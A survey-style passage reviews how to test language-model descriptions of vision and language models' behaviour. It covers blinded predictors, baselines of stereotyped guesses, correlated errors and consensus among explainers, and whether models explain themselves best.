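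*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* tests this on 130 vision models with planted preferences, such as a bird detector that responds less strongly unless the bird is on a beach. The main score is the share of correct predictions on 20 newly generated images, 10 predicted to get a strong response from the model and 10 a weak one. The scores of the paper's agent, SAIA, rose over successive rounds and exceeded those of a similar agent without the self-check.

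Part of that rise may come from repeated attempts, because the final score is calculated in much the same way as the check that SAIA had to pass. But one comparison method ran ten independent agents, kept the description with the best score, and still did worse than SAIA. Choosing the best of several attempts therefore can't explain SAIA's whole advantage.

A self-check uses the target's real outputs and can refute a description, as it did with the teddy-bear detector. Unlike in a blind test, the description determines the test inputs, so a self-check, like SASC's score, can miss that a description is too narrow. If a bench detector responds to benches that are wooden or on a beach, the description "wooden benches" will pass unless the generator happens to put a non-wooden bench on a beach.

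SAIA found both features in 20% of targets that responded to either one, compared with 80% of targets that required both. The researchers suggest the agent probably stops once it has found one feature. Someone who chose the test images independently, with rival descriptions in mind, would be more likely to include a metal bench on a beach.

The image generator can also add details it associates with the prompt. If the prompt is "a teddy bear in a classroom", the picture may include a child, and a detector that relies on the child will appear to rely on the classroom.

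SAIA did worse on targets with preferences that are rare in ordinary images, such as an apron detector that favours aprons worn by men. The researchers think the language model's priors and confirmation bias are the likely cause, although further rounds of self-checking improved these descriptions.

None of the comparisons included a description guessed from the object's name alone. For an apron detector, the guess might be that it scores aprons higher when women wear them, which is true of one benchmark model and false of its counterpart. Comparing guessed descriptions with SAIA's on both models would show how much SAIA's descriptions depended on the models' outputs.

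### Could a stereotyped guess pass UNBOX's tests?

*UNBOX* (Carnemolla, Russo and colleagues, 2026) describes image classifiers from only the probabilities they return. For each class, such as "dog sled", a language model writes a prompt, an image generator turns it into a picture, and the classifier returns the probability of that class. Two language-model agents use the change in probability to revise the prompt. The system also tests individual words from the best prompts and reports the five with the highest probabilities.

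UNBOX doesn't receive the class name and normally starts from "a picture of a random object". When it finds the right subject among the classifier's 1,000 classes, that information must have come from the outputs. The words it adds are harder to assess, because a language model that has identified the class as "dog sled" can suggest "husky" and "snow" from general knowledge. UNBOX does check each word against the classifier, but the generator may draw a husky pulling a sled, in which case a high probability doesn't show that the classifier responds to huskies.

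Carnemolla and colleagues evaluate the five words on 30 classes by measuring the words' similarity to the class name, to common keywords in captions of the training images, and to other images of the class. For one classifier, ResNet50, UNBOX scored 0.64, 0.63 and 0.56. Random words scored 0.03 on all three measures.

A stereotyped description could pass all three tests. The class name would score perfectly on the first test, and it scored 0.90 on the third, compared with UNBOX's 0.56. Yet the name contains nothing about what a particular classifier has learned. Comparison with random words shows only that the description's words are related to the class, so the tests also need a baseline of words guessed from the class name.

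These tests can also penalise a faithful description. Carnemolla and colleagues report that the "space bar" class of a second classifier, ViT, responds to general scenes of typing, even if the key isn't visible. They acknowledge that an accurate description of this behaviour may score lower because it is less similar to the class name.

Another experiment used UNBOX's words to correct biased classifiers. One classifier relied on the background to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds, and UNBOX found "water" and "branch". The researchers used such words to identify training images with an unusual background, then retrained the classifier. Accuracy on the worst-performing group was 88.6%, compared with 62.6% after ordinary training. This is stronger evidence than similarity between words, because the description had to help correct the classifier. But somebody who knew only the class names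 might also have guessed "water", and the experiment didn't include such guesses as a baseline. UNBOX also started from the hint "a picture of a bird".

The paper lists human validation among its contributions but describes no such study. It also doesn't test whether the descriptions help anyone predict a classifier's outputs on new images. A blind test could use the two classifiers, ResNet50 and ViT, as controls for each other. If a description of ResNet50's "snorkel" class captures something specific to that model, it should predict ResNet50's errors better than the description of ViT's "snorkel" class does. If both descriptions only repeat stereotypes about snorkels, they would predict those errors about equally well.

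### When the predictor fills the gaps

Even a properly blinded predictor can score a description too highly if it shares the explainer's prior. Suppose the target responds to road transport and the explainer writes "vehicles". The test uses 10 words for road vehicles, 10 for trains, boats or aircraft, and 20 unrelated words. A predictor that takes "vehicles" literally gets 30 of the 40 right. A predictor that assumes, like the explainer, that "vehicles" means cars and lorries gets all 40 right.

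A no-description baseline doesn't remove this advantage. Without the description, neither predictor is told that the topic is vehicles, so both may do equally badly. The assumption helps only when combined with the vague description. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) acknowledges a similar objection to its own method, that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons.

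One remedy is to let the predictor answer "can't tell from the description" and count those answers separately. Another is to have a second reader, who also can't see the outputs, mark what the description literally implies for each input. If "vehicles" literally includes ferries but the predictor correctly rejects them, the correct prediction is due to the predictor, not the description. Using human predictors or a model from another developer may also help, although different models can share the same errors.

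Targets that break a familiar pattern are less vulnerable to the problem. One function in FIND maps countries to their capitals, except in South America. A predictor that reads "maps countries to capitals" will answer "Lima" for Peru and be wrong, even if it shares all the explainer's expectations about capitals.

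## Comparing descriptions from different explainers

Suppose two explainers read the same record of words and scores from a road-transport target. One writes "road transport" and the other writes "land transport". The target and the data are the same, so the difference must come from the explainers. They may have started with different priors, or one may have read the record more carefully.

The difference may also be due to chance, because the same explainer can write "road transport" on one run and "land transport" on the next. Haklay and colleagues ran their noise test three times at each level, and a comparison of explainers also needs repeated runs.

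### Separating the explainer from chance

Take one test word, "train". Let p be the share of explainer A's runs that produce a description predicting a high score for it, and let q be the same share for explainer B. The probabilities of disagreement are then:

- one run of A and one run of B: p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)
- two runs of A: 2p(1 − p)
- two runs of B: 2q(1 − q)

Suppose explainer A's descriptions predict a high score for a test word in a fraction p of runs, and explainer B's in a fraction q. Subtracting the average disagreement rate between runs of the same explainer from the rate between a run of A and a run of B leaves (p − q)², which is the disagreement due to the change of explainer. If p is 80% and q is 20%, a run of A and a run of B disagree 68% of the time. Two runs of the same explainer disagree 32% of the time, so the change of explainer accounts for 36 of the 68 percentage points.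 Averaging (p − q)² over many test words gives one figure for the pair of explainers.

The explainers also need to read the same record, which is difficult to arrange when they normally choose their own queries. Geng and colleagues found that models did worse with another model's queries than with their own, so a record that one explainer collected would favour that explainer. A record that neither collected is fairer, but it does not test how well they choose queries.

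*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) shows how much description scores depend on the data. The researchers had Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini describe internal features of two language models, and had Gemini Flash score all the descriptions. They also changed the wording of the descriptions and the random draw of example texts, one at a time.

They measured stability with the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. It is 1 if every feature keeps its score when the condition changes, and about 0 if a feature's score under one condition doesn't help predict its score under another.

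| What changed | Simulation, Pythia-160M | Simulation, Apertus-8B | Detection, Pythia-160M | Detection, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Explainer | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 | −0.05 | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Changing the explainer affected the simulation scores much more than rewording a description did, so the two explainers' descriptions differed in more than phrasing. But drawing new examples affected the scores far more than changing the explainer. If the two explainers had read different examples, the difference between their scores would mostly have come from the examples.

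The study has only two explainers and 100 to 267 features per condition. It also has no separate condition that runs one explainer repeatedly on the same examples, so some of the explainer effect may be due to chance.

### Comparing predictions instead of wording

Van der Ben and colleagues also found that similar wording could not serve as a sign of stable scores, because two standard measures of text similarity stayed high even when the scores changed a great deal. One would expect this if a small change in wording can alter many predictions. For example, "road transport" and "land transport" share a word and a general subject, but only "land transport" includes trains. Descriptions can also look very different and lead to nearly the same predictions, as with "road transport" and "lorries, bicycles and anything else you'd meet on a motorway or a street".

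A better comparison gives each description to the same predictor, in separate conversations, and collects its predictions for a list of inputs. Using one predictor for all the descriptions matters because two predictors might interpret the same words differently. Here are the literal predictions of three descriptions for five words:

| Word | "Road transport" | "Land transport" | "Motorised transport" |
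|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry | High | High | High |
| Bicycle | High | High | Low |
| Train | Low | High | High |
| Ferry | Low | Low | High |
| Rowing boat | Low | Low | Low |

Geng and colleagues include a test without a separate predictor, which they call functional evaluation. The explainer sees the past observations and predicts the target's output for a new input, without writing a rule. This measures how well the explainer has learned the target's behaviour, but it can't test a description, because the explainer may use patterns in the data that it would never put into words.

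### Using disagreements to choose the next query

The table also shows which words to try next. "Lorry" and "rowing boat" wouldn't help, since all three descriptions give the same prediction for each word. "Bicycle" separates "motorised transport" from the other two descriptions, and "train" separates "road transport" from the other two, so testing both words can distinguish all three. Testing "bicycle" and "ferry" wouldn't distinguish the road and land descriptions, because both words only separate "motorised transport" from the others.

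Real scores aren't always this clear, as the 0.41 for "bicycle" on FIND's road-transport function showed.

This method finds only errors that the explainers don't share. If the target also responds to "traffic" and all three descriptions cover only vehicles, "traffic" will never appear on the list of disagreements. Some queries therefore need to come from another source, such as a random sample of words or a person who hasn't read the descriptions.

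### Why agreement can be weak evidence

If three explainers each misdescribe 30% of targets and their errors are independent, all three are wrong in 0.3³ = 2.7% of cases and all three are right in 0.7³ = 34.3%. If we treat their descriptions as identical whenever all three are wrong, a unanimous answer is right with probability 0.343/(0.343 + 0.027), or about 0.93.

Explainers trained on similar text may make correlated errors. Suppose all three are wrong in 20% of cases because they share an expectation, such as that a target responding to cars and buses must respond to land transport. If each explainer's overall error rate is still 30%, each one must err independently in 12.5% of the remaining cases, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3.

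| | Independent errors | Shared expectation |
|---|---|---|
| One explainer is right | 70% | 70% |
| All three are right | 0.7³ = 34.3% | 0.8 × 0.875³ = 53.6% |
| All three are wrong | 0.3³ = 2.7% | 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ = 20.2% |
| A unanimous answer is right | 93% | 73% |

The three explainers now agree in 74% of cases instead of 37%, but an answer they agree on is barely more likely to be right than a single explainer's. Unanimous answers become less reliable as more explainers are added, and with ten they would be right only 51% of the time. At least one of the ten would usually make an independent mistake when the others were right, while their shared expectation would still lead all ten to the same wrong answer.

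Counting every all-wrong case as agreement understates the reliability of unanimous answers from independent explainers. A description can be wrong in many ways, so three unrelated mistakes would seldom match. If they never matched, a unanimous answer from independent explainers would always be right. The figure for explainers with a shared expectation would still be 73%, because the shared expectation leads them to the same wrong description.

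### How often language models share errors

The 20% in this example is an assumption. Judging how realistic it is would require descriptions of the same targets from many explainers, along with the correct answers. No study described here reports how often explainers' errors coincide in such descriptions. The available measurements of coinciding errors come mostly from tests with fixed answers.

In the largest study, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models gave the same answer when both were wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* reports that on Helm, with 71 models, they agreed 60% of the time, compared with 33% if models picked wrong answers at random. On a HuggingFace leaderboard with 349 models and usually ten options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

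Random picking is a low standard, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. The concern with an explainer is that it may choose a tempting wrong answer.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after controlling for company and architecture. Using models from different companies doesn't guarantee that their errors are independent. On Helm, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

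Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Two models that are each 90% accurate will agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement that independent models of the same accuracy would show:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the observed agreement, calculated from the probabilities the models give each option, and c_exp is the agreement expected from independent models. A similarity of 0 means the models agree only as much as independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. Across 130 models, similarity between models from different developers rose with capability. Question difficulty explained little of this trend.

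Similarity between models also affected grading. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 others without an answer key, and every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even after allowing for accuracy. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. A judge that shares an explainer's priors may likewise accept the explainer's mistakes.

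A newer study includes current models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had language models choose the better of two responses and compared their choices with trusted labels. They summarise a group of n judges by its effective size:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs, with an error correlation of 0.56. The three therefore had an effective size of 1.4. The explainers in the worked example have almost the same values, a correlation of 0.58 and an effective size of 1.4, so that example isn't extreme by this standard. The match is only in the correlation, since these judges were wrong about 8% of the time and not 30%.

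Five smaller open models shared fewer errors with the leading models than the leading models shared with one another. A mixed group of 11 judges had an effective size of 3.8, but its majority vote was right on 91.5% of the pairs, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. A weak explainer could similarly help find disagreements to test, even if its vote would make the final answer worse.

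Three other studies from 2026 point the same way:

- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.
- *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) uses a stricter comparison, which allows for each model's habit of choosing certain options. GPT-4.1 still shared more wrong answers with two Claude models than chance would predict. The result for a third, Claude Opus 4.7, was not statistically significant. The test had only 46 questions.
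- *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) is more favourable to consensus overall, but it examines six cases in which every model gave the same supposedly wrong answer. Two were marking errors. The other four came from a convention or assumption that the models shared, such as reporting enthalpy per mole.

These results apply to descriptions only by analogy. An open-ended description can be wrong in more ways than a multiple-choice answer, so explainers should make matching errors less often. But they may all choose familiar categories such as "land transport", much as they might all choose the same tempting wrong option.

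### Consensus as a measure of reliability

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement between explainers to help people decide which descriptions to trust. The study used descriptions of 16,384 features of Gemma-2-9b from Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Its software splits the descriptions into phrases, groups phrases with similar meanings, and calculates a consensus score from 0 to 1. If each explainer writes one phrase, the score is 1 when all three phrases fall into the same group and 0.33 when only two do.

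Three explainers that all described a road-transport feature as "transport" would get the full score for agreement, even though the description is too broad. Kim and colleagues recognise that consensus may reflect shared biases, so they also show users three scores for how well each description separates texts that activate the feature from texts that don't. However, the texts that don't activate it are sampled at random and would rarely include one about a ferry, so these scores could miss the error too.

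The comparison also doesn't isolate the explainer's effect. Llama received 20 examples from across each feature's range of activation, while the GPT and Gemini descriptions came from an existing database and were based on different inputs. Some disagreements may therefore come from the examples, which had a large effect on scores in the study by van der Ben and colleagues.

Three interpretability researchers tried the system. One of them usually read the phrases the explainers agreed on before reading the examples. For one feature, the phrase was "missing". The researcher found few matches for that idea in the examples and marked the descriptions as inadequate, but later noticed paraphrases such as "citation omitted" and accepted the descriptions. This researcher reversed three judgments in this way. The other two formed their own hypotheses from the examples first and reversed none. Three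 people are too few to establish an effect, but reading the examples first takes little effort.

### Are stronger explainers more accurate?

In FIND, GPT-4 described the same functions better than GPT-3.5 and the Llama-2 models did, including when all of them read the same ten inputs. *FADE* (2025), which scores descriptions of internal features on four measures, also reports that more capable explainers did better on nearly all of them. Paulo and colleagues found that larger explainers produced higher-scoring descriptions, but the advantage had limits, as Claude's scores were very close to those of Llama 3.1 70B.

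*Semantic Regexes* (2025) compares GPT-4o with GPT-4o-mini and finds the same ranking of description formats with either model. But each model served as both explainer and evaluator, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of a stronger explainer.

These studies give some evidence that stronger explainers are more accurate, at least up to a point. This evidence depends on the scores, which can be too lenient towards broad descriptions. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) investigates shortcuts in the test data behind scores for internal features. In one check, a scorer is trained with the explanation left blank. If a blank explanation scored nearly as well as a real one, a small lead for one explainer would be weak evidence that its descriptions are more accurate.

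A stronger explainer probably writes more fluently whether it is right or wrong, so its errors could be harder to notice even if it makes fewer of them. These comparisons don't test this directly, because none of them had readers rate how credible each explainer's descriptions were and then checked the same descriptions against the target.

### A model explaining itself

Li and colleagues tested whether a target model is its own best explainer. Their "privileged access hypothesis" is that a model trained to explain its own computations can do so more accurately than another model trained to explain them. The access is to internal activations, the numbers a model computes while processing a text, so the study is mostly about a different task from describing a target through its inputs and outputs.

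In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned separate explainers to describe which texts activate a given internal feature of the target, Llama-3.1-8B. One explainer was a copy of the target, and the target itself stayed unchanged. Each explainer received the feature directly, as a list of numbers inserted among the words of its prompt. If an explainer's internal dimensions differed from the target's, an added layer converted the numbers.

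A separate model then used each description to predict activations. The scores below are correlations multiplied by 100. The last two columns show how well the explainers, which were trained only on features, could describe whole activations and the difference between two activations.

| Explainer | New features | Whole activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (copy of the target) | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
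| Llama-3-8B | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random starting converter | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained converter | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |

The copy of the target beat a 70-billion-parameter model, almost nine times its size, on most of these tests. But Llama-3-8B, which is closely related to the target, did equally well. The larger model also improved sharply when the researchers first trained its converter to match the two models' activations. The advantage therefore seems to come largely from reading activations in a familiar form, which a similar model can also do. It does not help an explainer that never sees activations.

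Self-explanation also needed less training data. With 0.8% of the training features, the Llama explainer reached 71% of its final score, while Qwen reached 35% of its final score, which was lower than Llama's.

A second experiment tested whether explainers could predict the effects of changing a target's activations. For example, the target might process "Paris is the capital of" with some of its activations replaced by those from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer had to predict whether the answer would change, and to what. Llama predicted its own results exactly 48.6% of the time, while Qwen predicted Llama's results 41.7% of the time. Qwen predicted its own results 64.0% of the time, while Llama predicted Qwen's 54.1% of the time.

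When the researchers withheld the replacement activation from the explainers, the self-explainers' accuracy fell only to 45.2% and 59.9%. Both figures are still higher than the other model's, even though that model received the activation. Much of the self-explainers' advantage in this experiment must therefore come from something other than the activation. A model's own expectations about how such sentences continue may be a good guide to how its copy will continue them. In that case, the prior would help the explainer because the target shares it.

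The experiment closest to black-box description used no activations. The target model answered a multiple-choice question that ended with a hint, such as "Hint: A", and the explainer predicted what would happen without the hint. When Qwen was the target, Qwen was exactly right 62.7% of the time and Llama 14.6%. When Llama was the target, Qwen was still more accurate, at 33.1% against 18.2%, even though Llama was explaining itself.

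Li and colleagues still see a form of privileged access in these results, because each explainer predicted itself better than it predicted the other model. That comparison holds the explainer fixed and changes the target, so it also depends on how predictable each target is. An auditor usually has one target and chooses among several explainers, and Qwen predicted Llama's answers better than Llama did. Its lead came mainly from predicting what the new answer would be. On the simpler question of whether Llama's answer would change at all, Qwen scored 59.4 and Llama 58.2, a difference within the margin of error.
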